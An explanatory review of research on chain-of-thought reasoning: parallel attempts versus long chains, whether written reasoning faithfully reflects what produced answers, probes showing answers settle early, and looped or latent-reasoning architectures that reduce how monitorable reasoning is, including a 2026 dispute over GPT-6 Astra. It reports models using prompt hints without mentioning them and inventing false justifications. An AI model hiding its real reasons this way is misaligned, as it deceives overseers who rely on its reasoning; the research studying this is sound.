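Developers can spend extra tokens on one long chain or on many separate attempts. Suppose a problem consists of 20 choices between two options, and the information needed for each choice appears only after the model has made the previous one correctly. A model that records each result and continues from it needs 20 steps. If it had to make all the choices at once, it could only guess among $2^{20}$ combinations, and would need about a million attempts on average to find the right one.

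An attempt can also work out some of the choices and guess the rest:

| Choices worked out per attempt | Choices guessed | Average attempts needed | Total steps worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| 18 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| 15 | 5 | 32 | 480 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0 |

Each choice left to chance doubles the number of attempts needed. The solver also needs a way to recognise the right answer. A vote wouldn't find it, because guessing produces the right combination no more often than any particular wrong one. When the prompt contains all the information, real models have an advantage over this blind guesser because they can follow several steps in a forward pass. Astra, for example, can follow ten look-ups.

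In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) study the same trade-off on maps. The model receives a list of links between places and must say which of two destinations connects to the starting point. Assuming a standard conjecture about TC0, they prove that a single chain can solve every such problem if it is long enough, while a vote among short chains of fixed length does little better than guessing on large maps. The limit on voting holds even if the number of chains grows as a power of the map's size, because voting is itself a shallow parallel operation.

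In one set of experiments, each map had a series of junctions with a short route, a longer route and a dead end. Some small transformers learned to write only the shortest route. Others learned to search, writing down each place they visited, including those on dead ends. On maps with five junctions, the searching model always found a destination and the shortest-route model never did.

The shortest-route model couldn't look far enough ahead to tell the routes apart, so in effect it chose at random. On a map with $d$ junctions, a random search takes the shortest route with probability

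$$\frac{1}{3 \times 4^{d-1}}$$

The formula gives 1 in 48 for three junctions and 1 in 768 for five. The results of repeated attempts on three-junction maps closely matched it.

Three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters also needed long chains. Even on maps with only two junctions, they needed about a thousand tokens to do noticeably better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Extra attempts helped little until the chains reached that length.

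Separate attempts become more useful once each has a reasonable chance of success, because even a few are then likely to include a correct answer. They can also run simultaneously, while a chain ten times as long takes at least ten times as long to write. A long chain also takes more computation per token, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues conclude that beyond a certain length, adding attempts is more efficient than lengthening the chain. That length depends on the task, and for their small searching model, one longer chain always made better use of a given number of tokens than separate attempts did.

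A separate attempt can also avoid a bad start. The sharp falls that Bachmann and colleagues observed mean that going back to an earlier point in a chain is sometimes more promising than continuing it, and a new attempt omits the unhelpful text. To benefit, a user has to be able to pick out the correct answer, which is possible when a program can check the answers or when the correct answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, so that a vote will find it.

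## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Even if written steps raise a model's accuracy overall, they may not have produced a particular answer. A model can settle on an answer in its first forward pass and then write reasoning that leads to it. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The evidence suggests that models often write reasoning they don't need on tasks they can do in one pass, and mostly rely on it for tasks they can't.

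### What faithfulness can mean

Researchers use the word "faithful" to mean at least three things about written reasoning: that it caused the answer, so different text would have led to a different answer; that it mentions everything that influenced the answer; or that it describes the steps the network carried out internally.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives an example of how written reasoning can reveal only part of how a model reached its answer. The model can't solve a maths problem, but its prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In one imagined response, the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. This shows the calculation but hides the clue. In another, the model writes that an image seems to indicate 23, which reveals the source but shows none of the arithmetic.

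To test whether the text caused the answer, a researcher could change the 16 in the first response to 18 and let the model continue. If the model now answers 25, it was relying on the written number, even though its story about the dream was false. If it still answers 23, it may have done the sum internally.

Written reasoning can also cause the answer without describing everything the network did. Each written step comes from a forward pass with its own hidden calculations, and a model's account of those calculations can be wrong. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 included carrying the 1, but the model had used a different method.

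### Changing the text and watching the answer

Lanham and colleagues, who ran the 2023 test with dots, used the same model and the same eight sets of questions to find out whether the written reasoning caused the answer. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question, with an average length of about four sentences.

In one test, researchers cut off each chain of reasoning after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer each time. If the model gave the same answer with most of the chain missing as it did with the full chain, the missing part had probably not produced that answer.

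In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. When the inserted sentence changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and then chose 4.67%.

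The table gives, roughly, the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where they cut the chain or inserted the mistake.

| Questions | Changed after cutting | Changed after a mistake | Gain from written reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 44% | 52% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 26% | 31% | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12% | 21% | +3.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 5% | 11% | +2.3 |
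| ARC-Easy (school science) | 2% | 7% | +0.8 |

The model could answer 88% of the harder science questions and 96% of the easier ones without written reasoning, so it rarely needed the text. The LogiQA results show that the text can affect many answers without improving overall accuracy.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the reasoning carried hidden information. Another model, which hadn't seen the question, paraphrased the beginning of each chain, and the original model continued it. Accuracy hardly changed, so the benefit didn't seem to depend on the exact wording.

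Larger models relied less on the written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, it changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, where the team could control the difficulty, reliance on the reasoning fell with larger models and easier sums.

A model that continues after an inserted mistake may correct it, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the text. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no separate way to observe the model's internal process, so their results are better evidence about whether the text affected the answer than about whether it described that process.

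### Hints that models use without mentioning

Hint tests check whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. Researchers add a hint to the prompt that points to one option, check whether the model switches to that option, and then look for any mention of the hint in the reasoning.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 difficult tasks. One version reordered the options in the solved examples so that the right answer was always (A). This influenced the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention the pattern. When biases like this one pointed to wrong answers, the models often wrote reasoning supporting those answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

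A hint can have this effect in two ways. The model may give the hinted answer regardless of what it wrote. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* interprets Turpin and colleagues' work as evidence against the simple picture in which the question determines the text and the text alone determines the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes the other way, in which the hint nudges the model's many small choices about which points to raise as it writes. The text then does lead to the answer, and a reader who checks the logic may find no gaps.

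One could distinguish these cases by copying the reasoning into a prompt without the hint. If the model still gives the hinted answer, the written reasoning is enough to produce it.

In April 2025, Anthropic reported a test of whether two reasoning models mention the hints they use. Some prompts said that a Stanford professor had indicated a certain answer, and others included the answer in made-up metadata. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For a more worrying group of hints, including one that said the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Responses that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space.

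Anthropic then trained Claude further on hard maths and programming problems, expecting a model that relied more on its written reasoning to mention more of the hints too. Mentions increased at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA's graduate-level science questions.

In another experiment, researchers rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that the hints indicated. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification instead. Anthropic gives the example of a medical question where the hint pointed to fish, so the model argued at length that fish increases the risk of cancer.

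*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that counting missing mentions as unfaithful confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one, since it assumes that a step-by-step text could fully describe what the network computes. The objection is fair for omissions, but it doesn't apply to the invented justifications.

Models may also reach the hinted answer without using the hint. When METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 198 GPQA questions without hints, it got 52 wrong, then answered 16 of those correctly on a second attempt. Anthropic's later tests corrected for random guessing, but not for a model that had already ruled out some of the options.

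The most important objection is that these hints are easy to use. A model can copy an answer from a prompt within one forward pass, without needing to write about it. Anthropic acknowledges that its tasks weren't hard enough to require written reasoning. It also found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, but this doesn't count against the objection, because a harder question doesn't make the hint any harder to copy. Testing the objection requires hints that are themselves difficult to use.

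### Hints that take work to use

METR did this in August 2025 with 131 clues, ranging from plain statements of the answer to puzzles. In one of the harder clues, an email describes a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8 inches. A reply explains that the target answer is the pasta's original length plus 4, or 15.

METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B on maths problems with whole-number answers, so that the models couldn't succeed by choosing among four options. It kept only problems that a model had failed in all ten attempts when given no clue. A correct answer when given a clue was therefore good evidence that the model had used the clue.

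METR also asked each model to decode the clues immediately, without written reasoning. It counted a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model's chance of decoding it immediately was 1% or less. Every model could immediately decode the three clues that METR had copied from Anthropic's tests.

METR examined 21,272 responses in which the model had used a clue that required written reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed how it decoded the clue nor mentioned using it. Under a stricter standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on hard clues. For example, a model might write out the whole calculation but give a false reason for doing it.

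The experiment's design made this result partly predictable. If a model can decode a clue only by writing, and it gets the answer right, the text must contain its working in some form. But that working could have been unreadable, and the experiment shows that people could follow it.

The setting was also artificial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote a prompt that pushed the models to use them. METR notes that the prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often.

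Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026), repeated a similar experiment by Emmons and colleagues on 11 newer models. When a simple hint pointed to a wrong answer, every model sometimes chose that answer without mentioning the hint. This happened more often than the model chose the same answer with no hint, and the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, the difference was at most 5 points.

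Part of that contrast comes from the scoring. For a simple hint, the model had to attribute its answer to the hint, but for a complex one it only had to show the calculation. Models also followed complex hints much less often, and Dhoot points out that they may have ignored these hints or been unable to decode them.

Dhoot then measured how much written reasoning helped each model decode different kinds of hint. In one kind, the hinted option was given by the remainder when a product such as 381 × 350 is divided by 4. Most models needed written reasoning for this, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Longer numbers made little difference, perhaps because the remainder depends only on the last two digits of each number.

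So a hint that forces one model to write out its reasoning may not force another. As models become able to do more in a single pass, more of what influences their answers will need no written reasoning. Dhoot also found, however, that models usually wrote out the decoding even when they could do it without writing. They left it out less than 30% of the time for every combination of model and hint type. These models apparently write more than they need to, and training could change that.

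### Answers that settle before the text ends

Several studies from 2026 estimate when a model settles on its answer. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal vectors. They also made the model answer early, and asked another language model to identify the answer from the text alone.

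If the probe can predict the answer long before a reader of the text can, the model may be writing as though it were still undecided. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% from the start, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

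They measured the difference in how fast the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose as the chain went on. A difference near zero means the two rose at about the same rate.

| Model | MMLU | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

MMLU mostly tests recall, whereas GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions that often need several steps. The results suggest that reasoning is much more performative on MMLU than on GPQA Diamond, though the contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS. The measure also misses a constant lead, so it would be zero even if the probe were always 20 points ahead of the reader.

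Some of the text R1 wrote on GPQA was also unnecessary. When the team stopped R1 once the probe was 80% confident, it used half as many tokens and kept 97% of its accuracy. On MMLU, stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

Boppana and colleagues argue that passages where the model backtracks or reconsiders usually reflect real uncertainty. On MMLU, such passages made up 2.0% of the steps in chains where the probe's confidence was high throughout, and 4.5% in other chains. This only partly supports their argument, because the model still sometimes wrote as if it were reconsidering when the probe showed no sign of uncertainty.

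Other studies also find that answers settle early. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of each possible answer after every reasoning step. The models typically shifted from changing guesses to one stable, confident answer, often in a single step and well before the text ended. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of performance.

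Decisions about what to do can form even earlier. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal vectors whether it would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they altered the vectors to reverse the decision, the model's behavior changed in between 7% and 79% of examples, depending on the model and test. The written reasoning often justified the new decision. Changing the vectors provides stronger evidence than prediction alone because it shows that the early signal can affect what the model does. At the lower end of that range, though, most decisions did not change.

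Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when nine open models committed to the correct answer with when that answer appeared in their written reasoning, using seven sets of questions. At each step, they used the logit lens to estimate the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 0.3. They also checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text by that step. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps, on average.

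Li and colleagues detected 168,302 mismatches, of which 58.0% were steps where the internal signal hardly changed while the model kept writing. They interpret these steps as text the model wrote after it had settled on its answer. Replacing them had almost no effect on accuracy. Cutting the reasoning off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. These experiments support the view that much of this text did not help produce the answer.

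### Answers that appear only at the end

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found much less planning on tasks that take many steps. They trained probes on the model's internal vectors to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the reasoning. The model's latent planning horizon is how far ahead these predictions work.

On parity, where the model counted digits one at a time, the probe was close to chance until the end. For Qwen3-32B, it assigned the final answer a probability of 51% after the model had counted the second-to-last digit and 94% after the last. The whole string was in the prompt from the beginning, and parity can be computed efficiently in parallel, but the model evidently wasn't doing that, so its answer depended on the written count.

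In another task, the model had to decide whether two points belonged to the same loop of links. The answer became predictable only once the model had written out a complete path or loop. The probes could estimate the length of the reasoning for parity, but probably because longer strings take longer to count. Their estimates were poor on the loop task, where the length of the prompt doesn't indicate the length of the reasoning.

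On common-sense and exam questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. Xu and colleagues describe this early signal as a rough impression rather than a finished plan. The signal was less accurate than the answers the model gave without written reasoning, and much less accurate than those it gave after reasoning.

They also tried skipping the written reasoning when the probe was confident within the first five tokens. At their stricter setting, Qwen3-32B skipped it on 16.2% of common-sense questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions, 1.2% of GPQA questions and no parity questions. Average accuracy fell by 0.03 points.

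Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured how much a model's answers improve as it writes out its reasoning in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*. They stopped Qwen3-14B at different points in its reasoning on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and made it answer. If it had finished before the stopping point, they used the answer it had already given.

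| Limit on reasoning tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| None | 76.8% |

The model could answer half the questions immediately, and about a quarter more only after reasoning. The content of the reasoning mattered, since replacing it with reasoning of the same length from another question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, averaged over the stopping points. Carlon and colleagues caution that a forced answer shows which answer is available at that point, not when the model decided on it.

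### Whether difficulty explains the disagreement

How early an answer becomes predictable during the reasoning depends largely on how hard the task is for that particular model in a single pass. Answers become predictable early on questions of recall and common sense, and late on parity and similar tasks. Counting the 1s in a string is easy for a person, but Qwen3-32B needed to write out its count. Boppana and colleagues found that the full 671-billion-parameter R1 had its answers to MMLU questions available almost from the start, while the answers of a 1.5-billion-parameter version became predictable mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

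The results of Li and colleagues fit this explanation less well. The internal signal and the text agreed least on ProsQA, a planning task on which written reasoning helps a lot. If a model had settled on the right answer at the start, writing should not have helped it so much. One model got 98.3% of ProsQA questions right, yet its internal signal agreed with its text on only 32.9% of steps. Across 35 combinations of model and task, agreement tended to be lower where written reasoning helped more (a correlation of −0.42), although this depended heavily on ProsQA.

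Problems with the measurement may explain some of this. On a question with two possible answers, a model that is only guessing can give the correct one a probability above 0.3. The text also counts as having reached the answer as soon as the correct answer appears, even if the model is still considering other options. Agreement on MMLU-Pro was 89.5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 19.3% for the 14-billion one and 89.7% for the 32-billion one. Neither difficulty nor model size would produce that pattern, so the measure probably also reflects something else, such as how each model words its answers.

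The methods also measure different things. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the chance that a model would be right if it answered now from the chance that it will be right if it continues. Halfway through a long multiplication, a reliable model might have almost no chance of giving the right product immediately but a 95% chance of getting it in the end. A probe trained to predict whether the final answer will be correct would give a high probability, while an answer forced at that point would be wrong. That probability would reflect the model's reliability, not an answer the model already had.

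Reasoning that comes after the model seems to have settled on an answer can still matter. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python on which the probe assigned 90% confidence to an option that was right only for an older version. Later in its reasoning, R1 identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer. If such corrections are rare, cutting the reasoning short will hardly affect average accuracy, even though the corrections depend on the reasoning that was cut.

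Models sometimes fail to correct a wrong answer as they reason. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model answered multiple-choice questions about images. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option was already ahead at the midpoint of the reasoning and stayed ahead at every later check. The study looked only at questions the model got wrong, so it doesn't show how often later reasoning corrected an initially wrong answer.

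## Models that take serial steps outside the text

An ordinary transformer can extend its serial computation only by writing more text, because only the chosen token returns to its first layer. Some newer models add serial steps without writing text. Looped transformers run the same layers several times before producing each token. Models with a latent chain of thought feed an internal vector back into the first layer in place of a token. If written steps help mainly by adding serial depth, these models should need less text for long calculations but gain little on recall and judgement. Most published results fit that expectation, though they come largely from small models.

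### Running the same layers again

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model released in July 2026, is a simple example of a looped transformer. It has 22 blocks (another word for layers), and Raschka explains how it uses them:

1. The vectors go through blocks 1 to 22 in the usual way.
2. The network feeds the output of block 22 back into block 1 instead of predicting a token from it.
3. The vectors go through the same 22 blocks again, and only then does the network predict the next token.

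This makes 44 block applications per token. The last 22 reuse the weights of the first 22, in the same order.

The loop lets early blocks use the results of later ones. Suppose that, for the question of when Obama's wife was born, block 15 identifies Michelle Obama but block 9 stores the dates of birth. A single pass through the 22 blocks identifies her only after block 9 has run. In the looped model, block 9 runs again as the 31st application, when the vector already represents her. An ordinary network with 44 different blocks could look up the date only if training had also stored it in a block after the one that identifies her.

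*Beyond Parameters* (2025), a paper Raschka discusses, reports that looping hardly changed how much information a model could memorise with a given number of parameters, but improved performance on multi-step maths problems.

Looping reduces the number of weights a model stores, but not the computation it does. Nanbeige stores about half as many block weights as a network with 44 different blocks, but does about as much work per token. It also needs as large a cache of keys and values, because the vectors that enter each block differ between the two passes. Its developers tried using one cache for both passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse. They found that using more than two passes brought only small gains and made training slower and less stable.

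### Choosing the number of passes

ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs a stack of 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192 block applications. A fixed number of passes gives every token the same amount of computation, whether it is a comma or the result of a multiplication.

The Universal Transformer, a 2018 design that applies a single block repeatedly, can run a different number of steps for each token. After each step, a small trained function computes a halting probability for every token. The network adds up each token's probabilities and stops updating that token once the total passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, it would stop after the third step. A maximum number of steps prevents it from continuing indefinitely.

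Ouro has a similar mechanism for choosing which pass supplies the output. But its released software computes all four passes before choosing, so an early exit saves no computation.

Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a 3.5-billion-parameter model that lets the user choose how many times some of its blocks run. Of its eight blocks, the first two and last two run once, and the middle four repeat. Each repetition receives the output of the first two blocks and the result of the previous repetition, so the input remains available throughout. The number of repetitions varied at random during training, which prepared the model to work with different amounts of computation.

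| Model | Different blocks | Passes through the repeated blocks | Block applications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Geiping and colleagues' model | 8 | 8 | 36 |
| The same model | 8 | 64 | 260 |

The benefit of extra passes depended on the task. Raschka reports that the model's performance on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, largely levelled off after about eight passes, but that more passes helped with GSM8K's maths problems and HumanEval's programming tasks. Written reasoning also tends to help more with maths than with common-sense questions, so extra passes and written reasoning may supply some of the same missing computation.

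Developers haven't kept adding loops, however. According to a literature survey in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the largest looped model so far, Loopie, has 20 billion parameters and uses only two passes, and some smaller models became unstable with more than a few. An AI model wrote the survey, and the post's author had not read most of the papers, so the details are uncertain.

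The savings also depend on what researchers hold equal. *SMELT* (2026) compared looped and ordinary models with about the same computation per token, number of parameters and cache size. The looped models ran the middle half of their blocks twice and used narrower vectors to offset the extra computation. The paper estimates from the trend across model sizes that looping reduces the training computation needed to reach a given loss by 6.8% to 18%.

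Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, cites unnamed studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, a much larger saving than SMELT's. SMELT is probably the better guide to what a developer would save in training, because it matched the main costs. SMELT's smaller saving is still worthwhile, but it gives developers less reason to adopt looping than Kahn's figure would.

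### Feeding back a vector in place of a word

Latent reasoning can add much more depth than a few loops. The best-known version is Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method from researchers at Meta. The model first reads the question as usual. After a marker that opens the reasoning, it feeds the vector from its last layer into the first layer at the next position, without choosing a token. After repeating this for several steps, it returns to ordinary text and writes the answer.

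Each step is a complete forward pass that starts from the previous step's result. A 48-layer model that takes six latent steps and then answers has a serial path of up to 336 layers, the same as if it had written six tokens before answering. With latent steps, though, the model does not have to compress each result into a single token.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared latent reasoning, in which a model takes serial steps outside the text, with written reasoning in versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. One problem asked how long John would take to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day. The version with written reasoning wrote 3 × 400 = 1,200 and 1,200 ÷ 20 = 60 before its answer, while the latent versions wrote only the answer.

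The two latent methods, CODI and SIM-CoT, use written reasoning in training. CODI trains one model to solve problems with either written or latent steps, and pushes its internal state just before the answer to be similar in both cases. SIM-CoT adds a second network trained to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding latent vector, so each vector has to represent a particular step.

| Reasoning before the answer | GSM8K (maths) | ECQA (common sense) |
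|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Latent, with CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Latent, with SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |
| Written | 61.9% | 62.9% |

On the maths problems, latent steps gave more than four-fifths of the improvement that written steps did, which is good evidence that a small model can get most of the benefit without producing words. On the common-sense questions, the model that answered immediately did best and the one with written reasoning did worst. As with looping, extra steps helped where the task required calculation.

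Some of the gain on maths may come not from added depth but from latent steps giving the model more positions to compute in, as filler tokens do. The scores come from a model with only a billion parameters, on problems that take at most eight steps. The gap between latent and written reasoning could be wider or narrower in a large model that normally writes thousands of tokens.

Training a model to do latent reasoning gives up some of the parallelism that made transformers popular. Each latent step takes the final vector from the previous step as input, so the hardware has to compute the steps in order, whereas it can process written text all at once.

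A model can also use vectors and words together, as the full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues does. Raschka reports that a one-billion-parameter base model of this kind wrote shorter solutions to maths problems with the same or better accuracy. The difference in length disappeared after the model was trained further to follow instructions, so feeding back vectors doesn't necessarily make a model write less.

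### How opaque serial depth grows

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare these designs by opaque serial depth, the longest serial computation between points that a person can read. They ask how this depth grows with the number of layers $L$, the size of the vectors $D$ and the number of tokens $T$.

Each layer of an ordinary transformer computes sums whose lengths depend on the model's width $D$, and attention also sums over as many as $T$ positions. A circuit can add numbers in pairs, so these sums take about $\log D$ and $\log T$ steps. Over $L$ layers, the circuit's depth therefore grows no faster than $L(\log T + \log D)$, up to a constant factor.

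A recurrent network replaces attention with a state that it updates at each token and passes to the next. A path of computation through its $L$ layers and $T$ tokens can go up at most $L$ times and across at most $T$ times. With latent chain of thought, the path can go through the whole network once for each of the $T_{\text{cot}}$ latent steps. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a looped transformer, which runs the whole network $k$ times per token, multiplies the depth by $k$.

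The last column of the table leaves out the logarithms and counts only layers. It assumes 48 layers and 10,000 tokens, with two passes for the looped transformer and 1,000 latent steps for the latent model.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Longest unreadable path, in layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | $O(L(\log T + \log D))$ | 48 |
| Looped transformer | $O(kL(\log T + \log D))$ | 96 |
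| Recurrent network | $O((L+T)\log D)$ | 10,048 |
| Latent chain of thought | $O(L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D))$ | 48,000 |

A longer text therefore hardly affects the depth of an ordinary or looped transformer, while a longer latent chain increases depth proportionally. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000 by their measure. Gemma 3 27B has a depth bound of 11,662 for one pass, so an equally deep network that took 1,000 latent steps would have a bound of about 11.7 million.

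The formula for recurrent networks gives an upper bound on depth, and some of these networks are much shallower. Mamba, a popular recurrent design, updates its state in a way that a circuit can also compute in parallel, much as a network can combine permutations in pairs. Sheffield and colleagues therefore count it as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. They reach a similar conclusion about DeltaNets, a related design used in the open model Kimi-K3.

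The figure for latent reasoning assumes nobody can read the vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is debatable, because a tool such as the logit lens might turn some of them into words. Sheffield and colleagues use a stricter rule. They count a point as readable only if the model outputs text there and first learned to do so from material people can understand. By that rule, a model that reasons in invented tokens has a high opaque depth, even though its tokens are as discrete as words.

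The modest figure for looped transformers holds only if the first pass at a new position can't read what the second pass cached at earlier positions, which is normally the case. If it could, a late result at one position would reach an early layer at the next, and the longest unreadable path would grow with the length of the text, as it does in latent reasoning. MBaert, who tested Astra on long chains of small calculations, has raised this possibility.

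### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique called recurrent depth, or looping, had improved the model but would make its reasoning harder to monitor.

Many AI safety researchers were alarmed. Greenblatt said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in vectors that people can't read. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique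 and taking it further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". A computation graph records which operations need the results of which others, so its depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another. Pachocki added that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less reliable, but for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

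That statement doesn't show whether Astra uses loops. As Raschka notes, it would also be true of a model with up to twice as many ordinary layers as GPT-4. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's layer count, but if it were 100, Astra could have 50 blocks that each run four times, or 200 that each run once.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | The Information's report |
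| OpenAI limited the looping to keep the reasoning readable | Kahn's paraphrase of OpenAI researchers |
| Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki's own words |
| Astra probably has three or four loops | A guess in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* |

Raschka considered it highly likely in September 2026 that Astra used some form of looping, but stressed that OpenAI hadn't officially confirmed it.

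OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states plainly that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but the cause is disputed. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at the company, attributed the change to the model's greater intelligence and not to its architecture. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) gives three reasons for the wider decline in monitorability, including models' growing ability to do without written reasoning, and doesn't mention looping.

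Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it. The account from OpenAI's staff carries some weight because they can see the architecture and outsiders can't. But greater depth is one way for a model to get better at answering without written reasoning, so the two explanations overlap.

### What a few loops would change

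Looping doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. Geiping and colleagues' model can still write a chain of thought, so Kahn's claim that a looped transformer's final answer is the only text it produces isn't generally true. Raschka points out that repeated layers add hidden computation before each token just as ordinary layers do. A model with 32 layers that run twice should therefore be about as easy to monitor as one with 64 layers that run once.

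A looped model may need fewer tokens because it can do more computation between them. Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach a given accuracy. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller version of Sol, uses about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance. Raschka takes this as a sign that more capable models generally use fewer tokens. Shorter reasoning is therefore weak evidence that a model is looped.

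How much a second pass adds depends on whether a task's steps can be combined. With the pairwise method, a network of 22 layers has enough depth to compose 16 permutations, and one of 44 layers has enough for 512. For iterated squaring, which has no known shortcut, doubling the depth only about doubles the number of squarings. A few loops could therefore greatly extend what a model can do without writing out steps on some tasks, but it would still need written steps for calculations that take hundreds of steps in strict order.

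Even doubling a model's serial depth might matter in practice. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites an estimate that a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its no-CoT time horizon. If looping worked as well as adding layers, running a network twice would multiply the horizon by about six. For comparison, the maths horizon OpenAI reports for Astra is 8.6 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

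That comparison can't show that looping caused the jump. The post's author has little confidence in the exact figure and expects loops to help less than new layers. OpenAI also hasn't said how deep GPT-5.6 Sol is, so its depth may be similar to Astra's. A proper test would compare versions of one model that differ only in the number of passes.

Researchers also disagree about how much depth is too much. Fabien Roger proposes that a model still reasons mainly in text if no more than 100,000 serial operations separate its readable tokens. He counts about 400 serial operations in one forward pass of GPT-3, so his limit would allow 250 passes per token. His count is coarser than that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, objects that a bound on depth is useful only if it is very low, and says that experts on circuit complexity agree. The results on permutations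 support Irving, since a few dozen layers are enough for a calculation that seems to need a thousand steps.

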